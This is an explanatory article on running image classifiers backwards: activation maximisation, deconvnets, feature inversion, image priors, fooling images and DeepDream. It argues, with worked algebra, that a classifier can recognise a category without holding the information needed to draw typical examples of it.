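# What reversing an image classifier can and cannot reveal about its knowledge of categories

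## What does it mean to run an image classifier backwards?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dumbbell" or "banana". For most of the 2010s, the standard kind was the convolutional neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. No programmer writes down what a dumbbell looks like, so it is hard to tell what the network has learned about dumbbells. One way to investigate is to run the classifier backwards, which means choosing a category, or some numbers from the middle of the series, and searching for an image that produces them.

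### One photograph, forwards

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses an eight-layer network for most of its experiments. A photograph of a dumbbell, for example, enters this network as a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 pixels, that slides across the photograph two pixels at a time. At every stop, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution. The sum is large where the patch of photograph resembles the pattern in the weights, so a filter with a light-to-dark boundary gives high values along the edge of the handle.

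The sums from one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map, or channel. Each number in the map is the activation of one unit, which many authors call a neuron. The network then sets every negative value to zero (rectification) and applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the map and makes the exact position of the edge matter less. After a further step that evens out contrast, the dumbbell has become 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers.

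Four more convolutional layers work in roughly the same way, but their filters slide over the maps from the layer below instead of over pixels. A filter in the third layer therefore responds to arrangements of simpler patterns and covers a larger area of the photograph than a filter in the first. The fifth layer produces 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. In the remaining layers, every unit takes input from every number in the layer below, and the last layer produces one score per category. The full set of activations at a layer is the image's representation at that layer.

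The raw scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for category $k$. Suppose there were only three categories, and the photograph's logits were 9 for dumbbell, 7 for barbell and 1 for banana. Softmax gives dumbbell a probability of about 88%, barbell about 12% and banana about 0.03%.

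Training grades this answer with a single number, the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$. The loss is about 0.13 if the label is dumbbell and about 2.1 if it is barbell. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how the loss would change if each weight went up or down slightly, and the training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus went through 1.3 million photographs 70 times this way, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. The loss depends on the picture only through the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives the probability of a category given an image, $p(y|x)$, is called a discriminative model.

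Their photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. A contest drew its training set of 1,000 categories from this collection. AlexNet, an eight-layer network with 60 million weights from the University of Toronto, won the contest by a wide margin in 2012 and turned the field towards convolutional networks. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a 22-layer network from Google that won in 2014. Most experiments on reversing classifiers use one of these two networks or a close relative.

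### Three ways of looking inside

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and keep the few that most strongly activate a chosen unit or channel. This shows which real images that part of the network responds to, but not what in those images causes the response. Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer channel whose top nine patches seemed to have little in common. They worked out what it was responding to with a deconvnet, a method for projecting activations back to pixels.

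They fed a photograph through the network, picked one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they worked back down one layer at a time. First they undid the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, using locations, called switches, that they had recorded on the way up. Next they rectified the values and applied the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. When they reached the pixels, they had a picture of the structures that had produced the activation. For the puzzling channel, the picture showed the grass in the background. The projections from different layers formed a rough hierarchy, with corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth.

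Zeiler and Fergus also checked the projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph and watching what changed. When the square covered the region that the projection had picked out, activity in the channel fell sharply. (In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face while leaving its ball in view changed the classifier's answer to "tennis ball".) So the projections do point at the right part of the picture. But their sharpness comes at least partly from the photograph itself, because the switches are taken from it and carry its layout down to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus add that the results are "not samples from the model".

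Activation maximisation does without the photographs. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, first considered searching a dataset and saw several difficulties with it: how many images to keep, how to find out what they share, and how to tell which part of each one mattered. They then pointed out that there was no need to stick to existing images at all. One can look for the best possible image directly:

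$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the network's fixed weights, and $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$. The condition under the "max" holds the overall size of the pixel values at $\rho$. Without it, the activation of a unit that adds up weighted pixels could grow without limit as the same pattern grew stronger. For a unit in the first layer, the solution is a scaled copy of its filter. Units in higher layers have no such simple solution, so Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, computed how the activation would change with each pixel, moved the pixels a small step in the direction that increased the activation, rescaled the image, and repeated until the activation stopped rising much.

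Running an image classifier "backwards" means running it forwards repeatedly on an image that changes a little each time. The method uses backpropagation, as training does, to find the direction of each change, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. The word "backwards" is slightly loose, because rectification and pooling discard information and can't simply be undone.

Erhan and colleagues were surprised that nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit, since the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Their result is not good evidence about ImageNet classifiers, because they used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, and the networks in their pictures had learned without category labels. The same procedure works less well in big classifiers. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski,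 Clune and colleagues (2015) described the usual results as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. They and others therefore add an image prior, a rule that favours natural-looking images, and maximise the activation minus a penalty for breaking the rule.

Researchers must also choose what to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about InceptionV1, lists options including one unit at one position, a whole channel, a category's logit, and its probability after softmax. The three-category example shows how the last two differ. If a change to the image lowers the barbell logit from 7 to 3, the probability of dumbbell rises from 88% to more than 99%, even though the dumbbell logit is unchanged. According to the article, maximising logits gives better-looking pictures. The standard explanation is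 that a category's probability can be raised by lowering the other logits, but the article adds that probabilities may just be harder to optimise.

Researchers have disagreed about whether optimising an image is worth the extra trouble when photographs are available. Zeiler and Fergus thought that the 2009 method needed careful starting points and gave no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that leave the response the same. The variety among a unit's top nine photographs gives some. Yosinski and colleagues replied, in effect, that many random starts also give variety, and they had a case where the photographs misled. One channel in their AlexNet-like network responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its top nine images contained only those. But it also responded to flowers on a blanket, and traces of flowers appeared in the optimised images. The top nine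 images are therefore a poor guide to what else a channel responds to less strongly.

Both methods start from a unit or a category and ask what drives it. Feature inversion starts from one particular image and asks how much of it has survived. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, fed a photograph $x_0$ through a network, kept its representation $\Phi_0$ at some layer, put the photograph aside, and searched from random noise for an image that minimises

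$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term measures how far the new image's representation lies from the stored one, and $R$ is an image prior with strength $\lambda$. Any image that produces the stored representation is a pre-image of it. The original photograph is one, but a layer that ignores lighting or viewpoint will have many others, and the differences among them show what the layer ignores. In one demonstration, the two authors recovered five visibly different pictures from the same 1,000 logits, all with practically the same network scores. They contrasted this with the deconvnet, which needs the switches from intermediate layers and so helps explain *how* an activation came about, whereas inversion uses only the stored numbers and helps show *what* information they contain.

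Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, traced the idea back at least to Linden and colleagues' work on early neural networks. They also showed that inversion and activation maximisation can share a search procedure and a prior and differ only in the target. Inversion looks for an image that matches stored activations, while activation maximisation looks for one that makes a single activation as large as possible. The prior matters to both because training on photographs leaves a discriminative network, in their word, "unspecified" on images unlike photographs, and a search from random noise starts with such an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, made inversion faster by training a second network to turn representations into images, and could recover rough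 contours and colours even from the category probabilities.

### What "knowing a category" can mean

When somebody claims that a network knows what a dumbbell is, the claim could be about recognition, about stored information, or about production.

Recognition is the ability to tell dumbbells from everything else in the set. It is the only ability that the training loss rewards, and accuracy on new photographs measures it directly.

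Stored information is whatever the weights and activations contain about how dumbbells look, such as that a short bar joins two matching heavy ends, whether or not it is used in the network's answers. A network can hold more or less of this information, and can hold it about things that are not among its labels. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responded to human, cat and lion faces in a network whose 1,000 categories did not include faces, presumably because faces are useful partial evidence for some of the categories it did have. Inversion can show that a layer holds this kind of information about the input photograph, which is less than holding it about dumbbells in general.

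Production is the most demanding, because it means making a new image of a dumbbell with everything present, in the right number and place. A generative model learns to do this by modeling how probable images are, either overall, $p(x)$, or within a category, $p(x|y)$. A sample from it should be a plausible picture.

A toy classifier shows that a system can recognise a category without being able to produce an example of it. Suppose the classifier has a channel that responds only to a round weight with a short bar sticking out of it, and the dumbbell logit is the sum of that channel's activations over the whole photograph. Suppose too that nothing else in its set of categories has such a part (so no barbells). The classifier would do very well on ordinary photographs, because the part distinguishes dumbbells from everything else in the set. But activation maximisation on the logit would not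 produce a dumbbell. An image with two of these parts scores 2 and an image with forty scores 40, so the search would fill the frame with weights and stubs of bar pointing in every direction. Joining two of them by a common handle would not raise the score. The classifier contains information about what the end of a dumbbell looks like, but not that the ends come in pairs, so even a better search could not recover that fact.

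Real networks are much more complex than this toy, and whether they resemble it has to be tested by experiment. Yosinski and colleagues described a common view that they do, in which discriminative training leads a network to detect jaguars by their spots and ignore their four legs, but they doubted that this view was complete. Their own pictures, made with simple hand-written priors, showed beetles with coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, and they concluded that the weights encode the spots and, to some extent, the legs. This is suggestive, but they chose the most interpretable pictures to print, and a few coherent beetles don't show how often the legs come out right. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) ran the search on the dumbbell category of a real network at Google and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

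## What does a classifier draw when asked for a category?

Two years before Google's dumbbell images, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the search that Erhan and colleagues had tried on small networks to an ImageNet classifier. As far as Simonyan and colleagues knew, they were the first to do this. Their network resembled AlexNet. Because it had learned from labelled photographs, each of its 1,000 output units stood for a known category, and they could draw a category by searching for an image that maximised its unit's output.

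### The search, step by step

Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image $x$ that solves

$$\arg\max_x \; z_c(x) - \lambda \|x\|_2^2$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the logit for category $c$. The second term is the sum of the squared pixel values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The network receives each pixel as a difference from the average training photograph, so zero means an average colour and the penalty grows as colours move further from that average.

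The search starts from an image of zeros. Each step works as in Erhan and colleagues' method, except that the penalty takes the place of rescaling the image:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - 2\lambda x\right)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The first term in the brackets moves each pixel in the direction that raises the logit, and the second pulls it back towards the average, more strongly the further away it is. The two terms cancel when $\partial z_c/\partial x = 2\lambda x$. So if the search reaches this balance, a pixel keeps a strong colour only if the logit is still sensitive to it.

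Programs often stop sooner. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes two stopping rules, which end the process either when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every picture. Either rule produces at best a local optimum, so a quite different image might score higher.

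Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a probability can also rise when rival logits fall, as in the example with the barbell. They tried probabilities too and got less distinct pictures. The derivative of softmax shows two things that could go wrong:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the part of each step that makes likely categories less likely. The factor $p_c$ in front is a separate problem because, with 1,000 categories and a blank image, it may be around 0.001, which makes the first steps tiny. This is one way probabilities could be "harder to optimise", the rival explanation in *Feature Visualization*. *Feature Visualization* also reports that a standard remedy, using logarithms to remove the factor, brought no improvement. This counts somewhat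 against the rival explanation, although the article reports it as general experience, without measurements.

Maximizing one category's logit doesn't stop another category's logit from rising even faster, so the same network may label the finished picture of a dumbbell "barbell".

### High scores for unrecognisable images

The penalty on pixel values is already a weak image prior. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used no image prior. They started from the average photograph plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a category's probability in a copy of AlexNet until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable.

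An evolutionary algorithm produced similar results without gradients. It kept the best image for each of the 1,000 categories, randomly changed one of them, and used the changed image to replace the best image in any category where it scored higher. When it changed pixels independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the classifier's median confidence was only about 22%, but 45 categories had images above 99%. When a small formula generated each image from the pixel coordinates, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

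Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. People would not have guessed the labels of the images they got, but anyone who knew the label could often see which features produced the score. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Many images also repeated one motif. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. The toy dumbbell classifier would behave the same way, because its score rises with every extra stub of bar.

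They concluded that such networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features "rather than the global structure of objects". The claim about low-level and middle-level features is well supported, but the claim about global structure is harder to infer from these images. A high score for a grid of buttons shows that buttons are enough for the label "remote control". A search that can reach 99.99% with buttons alone gains almost nothing by adding the remote's outline, so a missing outline doesn't show that the weights contain nothing about it.

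The labels partly carried over to other networks, so the images were not just quirks of one set of weights. A second network with the same design but a different random start gave the same top label to roughly two thirds of them. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to about a fifth of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with about one in a thousand expected by chance. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that discriminative training gives a model no measure of how plausible an image is.

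### What each constraint adds

Adding a penalty on pixel values made the pictures from gradient ascent more recognisable and the classifier's confidence slightly lower. The penalty does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a photograph would get the same penalty if all its pixels were shuffled. Most of the later constraints therefore concern how neighbouring pixels relate.

Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly as the search went on, which removes speckle but also softens the object's edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent pixels, which preserves edges better. If a row of pixels goes from black (0) to white (1), its total variation is 1 whether the change happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. If the penalty squared the differences, it would be 1 for the jump and only 0.1 for the ten steps,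 so the search would favour blur. Both penalties are high for speckle because its brightness goes up and down at every pixel.

With random shifts, or jitter, the program moves the whole image by a few pixels before each step. A fine pattern that raises the logit only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters is strengthened at one step and weakened at the next, while a pattern that works in any position keeps growing. Google used jitter for its 2015 pictures, and many programs now add random scaling and rotation. The benefits of these constraints overlap, and in one comparison total variation alone did as well as total variation with jitter. The constraints are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a pixel penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise features inside a network.

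When a program optimises an image in frequency space, it adjusts waves instead of individual pixels. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of these waves, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. In natural photographs the broad waves are by far the strongest. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that one of the most widely used methods rescales the waves to even out this imbalance before optimising them. Equal steps in the new coordinates then change the broad waves far more than the fine ones, so large shapes develop before speckle does. The rescaling matters because the transform alone only rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient steps come out the same after a rotation. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency representation itself with suppressing noise, but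 the random shifts, scalings and rotations in their algorithm probably suppress more of it.

A stricter version called MACO fixes every magnitude at the value for a typical natural image and lets the search change only the phases. The search can then control where edges go but can't add more fine detail than a photograph has. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the units that contribute most to a classifier's decision.

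### Right textures, no settled layout

With such constraints, the pictures usually become recognisable but remain odd. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that theirs combined different aspects of a category's appearance in one image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) described the method's typical faults as several ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces. The colours and textures may be right even when the number and positions of the parts are wrong.

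They traced the repetition to the gradient. Each step strengthens the existing ostrich and also starts new fragments of ostrich elsewhere, with the two kinds of change mixed together. None of the constraints above does much to prevent this, because an image with six heads can be as smooth as an image with one, withstand a shift of a few pixels just as well, and have an ordinary mixture of broad and fine waves.

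Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of duplicated objects. They had noticed that very heavy smoothing tends to leave one blurry object in the middle of the frame, so they started with a heavily smoothed image and then sharpened it, updating the centre more often than the edges. This produced far fewer duplicates, but it also built the usual composition of an ImageNet photograph into the search. A single centred milk can is therefore weak evidence that the network scores single milk cans higher than groups of them.

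The amount of repetition varies from network to network. Zhu and Cangelosi found clusters of ladybirds and butterflies in pictures from MobileNet, a small network with about 4 million weights, and more coherent pictures from InceptionV3, which has about 24 million. They took the class pictures as a sign that the last layer captures global structure and not merely texture. But the features they list as shared by all four of their networks are mostly local: red-and-black spots, orange-and-black wing texture and clusters of yellow-green shapes. A few categories inspected by hand aren't enough to establish whether the last layer captures global structure.

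Even a perfect search would find the image with the highest score, which need not be typical of any category. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, saw this in a model that predicts human brain activity from images. Pictures optimised for a face-selective region produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They call such pictures "super-stimuli rather than canonical exemplars".

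### The dumbbells and DeepDream

Google's dumbbell pictures came from this kind of search, with a prior that kept neighbouring pixels correlated. The pictures also showed arms, which Mordvintsev and colleagues took as a sign that the network had failed to isolate what makes something a dumbbell. They suggested that it might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The pictures support part of this. A rule about neighbouring pixels doesn't favour arms, so patterns resembling arms very probably raised the dumbbell logit in that network. But the network may not need an arm to recognise a dumbbell, and a dumbbell lying alone on the floor might score well. The suggestion about the training photographs is also a guess. Arms would raise the logit even if they appeared in only some of the dumbbell photographs, provided that they were more common there than in photographs of other categories.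 One could check by counting the arms in the training set, then covering them in test photographs to see how far the logit fell, as Zeiler and Fergus did with the Pomeranian's face, but Google's post reports neither test.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) checks optimised images against real photographs. It compares two methods of finding directions in a network's activations that are supposed to stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and optimises images for the directions each method finds. One method's images showed boats with more water and horses with more grass or hay than the other method's. The real photographs that best matched each direction differed in the same way, so the water and grass are much less likely to be accidents of the optimisation.

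The same Google post introduced a variant that became far better known. The program starts from an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects, instead of aiming for a category. One way is to maximise the sum of the layer's squared activations, which pushes each activation in proportion to its current size, so the strongest patterns grow fastest. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes more birdlike at every pass until a detailed bird appears. Google released the code as DeepDream, which grew into a small art movement, according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018).

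DeepDream pictures are poor evidence about any particular category, because their content depends on the photograph and the layer as well as the training set. Google's network had trained mostly on animals, and it filled the sky with them. A related experiment by Mahendran and Vedaldi is more useful. They started from a photograph of a red fox and exaggerated the features it activated. At the later layers, several extra fox heads appeared in the background, so repetition can occur even when the search starts from a single intact animal.

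### Chollet's magpie

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, drew a much broader conclusion from pictures like these in *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (2016). He ran the search on VGG16, an Oxford network, for the categories "sea snake" and "magpie". The network soon gave the first picture a 99.9% probability of being a sea snake, but the picture did not look like one. The magpie picture had some feather-like texture and "maybe a beak or two".

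He argues that if the network had the concept of a magpie in anything like the human sense, the image it scored highest as a magpie would look like one. That image doesn't, yet the network classifies magpies accurately, so accurate classification is no reason to credit a network with understanding. In his view, the network has only a hierarchy of filters and a statistical mapping from combinations of filters to labels.

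Chollet is right that accuracy doesn't establish possession of the concept, as the toy dumbbell classifier shows without any pictures. He also claimed that these networks do not understand what a magpie looks like, at least in any sense that people would recognise, but his pictures are weak evidence for that. His program maximised the probability after softmax and used no image prior, which is about the least favourable set-up available. Seven months earlier, Mordvintsev and colleagues had run the same basic search with a prior and concluded nearly the opposite, that classifiers hold "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too". The prior is a rule about neighbouring pixels and contains no information about bananas or magpies, so if adding it makes a banana appear, the information about bananas must already have been in the weights.

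Another problem with the first step of the argument is that people recognise plenty of things they can't draw. A classifier's failure to produce a magpie would be evidence that it lacks the concept only if producing one were a fair test, and Chollet doesn't argue that it is. He has since marked the post as very outdated and now recommends Keras' *Visualizing what convnets learn* instead, which makes the narrower claim that image classifiers break their inputs down over a set of texture filters.

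### One picture for many kinds of member

Some of the disorder may come from asking for a single picture. Bell peppers can be red or green, whole or cut open, alone or in a heap. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2016 that different areas of the image come to resemble different kinds of pepper because the logit doesn't specify which kind to draw. They therefore drew each kind, or facet, separately.

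They took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category and recorded the 4,096 activations each produced in the layer before the logits. They compressed these to two numbers per photograph, keeping similar images close together, and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest to its centre and used this blurry average as the starting image for activation maximisation. The rest of the search was unchanged.

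The "grocery store" unit now gave rows of produce in one picture and a shopfront in another. "Bow tie" gave ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Colours improved, and objects were more coherent. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took this as evidence against the conclusion of their 2014 paper, and wrote that classifiers do learn the global structure, details and context of objects.

The layout may have come from the photographs, since an average of 15 similar pictures already shows roughly where the sky, the grass and the bird belong. Nguyen and colleagues looked into this and called their observations inconclusive. When they started from a blend of two photographs, the search usually settled on one of the two types. It kept the colours and general scene but redrew the details, including the number of ostriches. With averages of 15 photographs, it often departed from the visible outline,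 for example by drawing a cheeseburger smaller than the one in the average. So the search does more than sharpen its starting image, but the general colour layout carries over.

In one failure, the search started from a stuffed pepper and produced a whole one. The network may never have linked stuffing to the category, or whole peppers may be so common that the search moves towards them from almost any starting image. In another, the researchers maximised the score for "fishing reel" from a photograph of a fish on grass, and the search added more fish but no reels. As with the arms, adding something that often accompanies the object was apparently enough to raise its score.

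*Feature Visualization* later described this approach as having limited success and proposed a simpler one, which optimises several images together and penalises them for resembling each other. This method needs no photographs as starting points, but it pushes the images apart even if the category has no distinct kinds. The article also acknowledges a limited understanding of the benefits of different versions of the method.

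### Matching photographs instead of maximising a score

Görgün and colleagues' VITAL imitates the activations produced by real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. For each category, it runs a random selection of real photographs through the network and records the activations in each channel at a few layers. It then alters a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. To measure the difference, it sorts the values from the new image and those from the photographs, pairs them in order, and adds up the squared differences. It keeps small penalties on pixel values and total variation.

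This discourages repetition directly. If photographs of dumbbells strongly activate some channel at two positions, an image that strongly activates it at twenty will match badly. But sorting discards the positions of the activations. Two weights joined by a bar and two weights in opposite corners could give one channel the same sorted list, and only a channel that responds to the whole arrangement would distinguish them. This may partly explain why VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, a weakness that Görgün and colleagues acknowledge in every method they compared.

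The pictures were tested first on the network that had produced them and then on CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. The figures below are for ResNet50, a common convolutional classifier, and give the share of pictures that received the intended label. DeepInversion is an older method that combines the logit with statistics of the activations.

| Source of the pictures | Label from ResNet50 | Label from CLIP |
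|---|---|---|
| Frequency-space optimisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

The top two figures in the ResNet50 column show the drawback of logits in practice. Those methods tried to raise the logit of the intended category, but in most cases the network still scored another label higher. The CLIP column shows a large gain for VITAL, and a study with 58 people also favoured it. However, the CLIP score can't be a measure of realism, because for one of the other networks VITAL's pictures scored 68.2% and real photographs 64.8%, even though Görgün and colleagues say that VITAL's pictures fall short of photorealism and sometimes resemble paintings by Manet.

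The improvement also changes what the pictures are evidence of. In its basic form, VITAL produces an image whose features match those of the category's photographs, whether or not the last layer uses those features to pick the label. The category's logit isn't part of the objective. If most dumbbell photographs contain arms, VITAL should tend to draw arms even for a network whose dumbbell logit doesn't depend on them. Görgün and colleagues recognised the same difficulty for units inside the network, where the picture for a unit that responds to beaks may also contain grass. For these units, they weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response.

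Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, group VITAL with activation maximisation all the same. Their complaint is that all these methods search for one extreme image, whose oddities partly reflect the hand-made constraints. They propose to draw many images from a tilted version of the distribution of natural images:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

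Here $p(x)$ is how probable an image is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation of interest, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. At $\beta = 0$ the samples are ordinary images, and as $\beta$ grows, images with a high activation become more common. Zhou and colleagues applied this to features inside the vision model DINOv3 rather than to a classifier's logits. The method also needs a model of $p(x)$, and they use a diffusion model, a generative model that has already learned from other images what objects look like. *DEXTER* (2025), which steers a diffusion model with text prompts, scores 0.94 on an automated measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for Yosinski and colleagues' 2015 method.

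## Why can a network recognise a category without being able to draw it?

Zhou and colleagues needed a diffusion model for $p(x)$ because a classifier doesn't provide it. Even a classifier that got every category's probability exactly right for every possible image would not determine which images are common and which almost never occur, as a few lines of algebra show.

### What a perfect classifier leaves open

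The joint probability $p(x,y)$ is how often image $x$ and label $y$ occur together. Adding it up over the labels gives $p(x)$, and dividing it by $p(x)$ gives the classifier's $p(y|x)$. Now take any function $h(x)$ that is positive for every image, multiply the joint probability by it, and divide by a constant $Z$ that makes the total 1 again:

$$p'(x,y)=\frac{h(x)\,p(x,y)}{Z}$$

The only other restriction is that $h$ must not grow so fast that the total becomes infinite. In this altered world, the probability of a label given an image is

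$$p'(y|x)=\frac{h(x)\,p(x,y)/Z}{\sum_{y'}h(x)\,p(x,y')/Z}=\frac{p(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x,y')}=p(y|x)$$

Because $h$ depends on the image and not on the label, it cancels. But it changes how common the images are, since $p'(x)=h(x)\,p(x)/Z$.

Suppose only three images exist: a blurry photograph that is probably of a dumbbell, a blurry photograph that is probably of a barbell, and a grid of loose dumbbell ends. Let $h$ be 1 for each photograph and 99 for the grid.

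| Image | Share of all images, before | Share of all images, after | Probability of "dumbbell", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable dumbbell | 50% | 25.3% | 90% |
| Probable barbell | 49% | 24.7% | 10% |
| Grid of loose ends | 1% | 50% | 99% |

From the first world to the second, the grid's share of the dumbbell images rises from about 2% to about 66%. A drawing of a typical dumbbell should therefore show a single dumbbell in the first world and a grid of loose ends in the second, yet the same classifier is perfect in both. It also has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss in both, because the loss at each image is lowest when $p(y|x)$ is correct for that image, however common the image is.

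A perfect classifier does fix how the categories compare at each image. For two categories A and B,

$$\frac{p(x|A)}{p(x|B)}=\frac{p(A|x)}{p(B|x)}\cdot\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}$$

The classifier's output and the overall frequency of each label together determine how many times more probable an image is among A's than among B's. Drawing an A requires knowing how probable one image is relative to another among A's, and $h$ can change that ratio freely.

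### The same gap in the logits

The gap is also visible in the network's own arithmetic. Add one quantity $c(x)$, which may differ from image to image, to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c(x)}}=\frac{e^{c(x)}e^{z_k}}{e^{c(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 100 to each of the earlier logits, 9 for dumbbell, 7 for barbell and 1 for banana, gives 109, 107 and 101 but leaves the probabilities at 88%, 12% and 0.03%. If the logits are logarithms of joint probabilities, adding $c(x)$ to them multiplies each joint probability by $h(x)=e^{c(x)}$.

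Training doesn't determine $c(x)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k$ for each wrong category and $p_k-1$ for the correct one, and these derivatives always sum to zero. If the photograph's label is dumbbell, the loss pushes the dumbbell logit up with a strength of about 0.12 and the other two down with a combined strength of about 0.12, so there is no net push to move all three together.

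Dai, Lu and Wu (2015), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the same freedom from the generative side. They write the distribution of images in category $y$ as

$$p(x|y)\propto e^{f_y(x)}\,q(x)$$

where $f_y$ is the network's score for the category and $q$ is a reference distribution that all categories share. Subtracting a common function from every score leaves the classifier as it was and corresponds to a different choice of $q$. (In Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, this "extra degree of freedom" becomes something to train.)

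This affects activation maximisation on a logit, because the search can raise the logit by increasing $c(x)$. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every image could therefore produce different pictures of a dumbbell.

To draw samples from an AlexNet that had trained only as a classifier, Dai and colleagues had to choose $q$ themselves. They chose Gaussian white noise, which looks like television static. The logarithm of the resulting distribution is, apart from a constant,

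$$f_y(x)-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. This is exactly what Simonyan and colleagues maximised, with $\lambda=1/(2\sigma^2)$. Their penalty on pixel values therefore amounts to an assumption that images are static until the category's score reshapes them. Nobody believes this about photographs, but the classifier offers nothing better to put in its place.

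### The most confident example is untypical

Searching for the highest probability instead of the highest logit removes $c(x)$ but runs into another difficulty, which an example with one number per "image" makes easy to follow. Let the members of category A follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the members of B one with mean +1 and variance 1. Both categories are equally common. The log-odds for B are then

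$$\log\frac{p(B|x)}{p(A|x)}=-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(x+1)^2}{2}=2x$$

and so $p(B|x)=1/(1+e^{-2x})$. At $x=1$, where B is most concentrated, the classifier gives B a probability of only about 0.881. At $x=5$ it gives 0.99995. But the density of B at 5 is $e^{-8}$ times its peak, or about 1/2981, and only around 32 in a million B's lie at 5 or beyond. A search for the most confident B would pass the typical ones and never stop, since the probability keeps rising with $x$.

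Fleuret's deep learning lecture *Optimizing inputs* illustrates this with people's heights. If men's and women's heights are normally distributed, a person three metres tall is even more likely to be a man than a person two metres tall is, although a three-metre man is extremely improbable.

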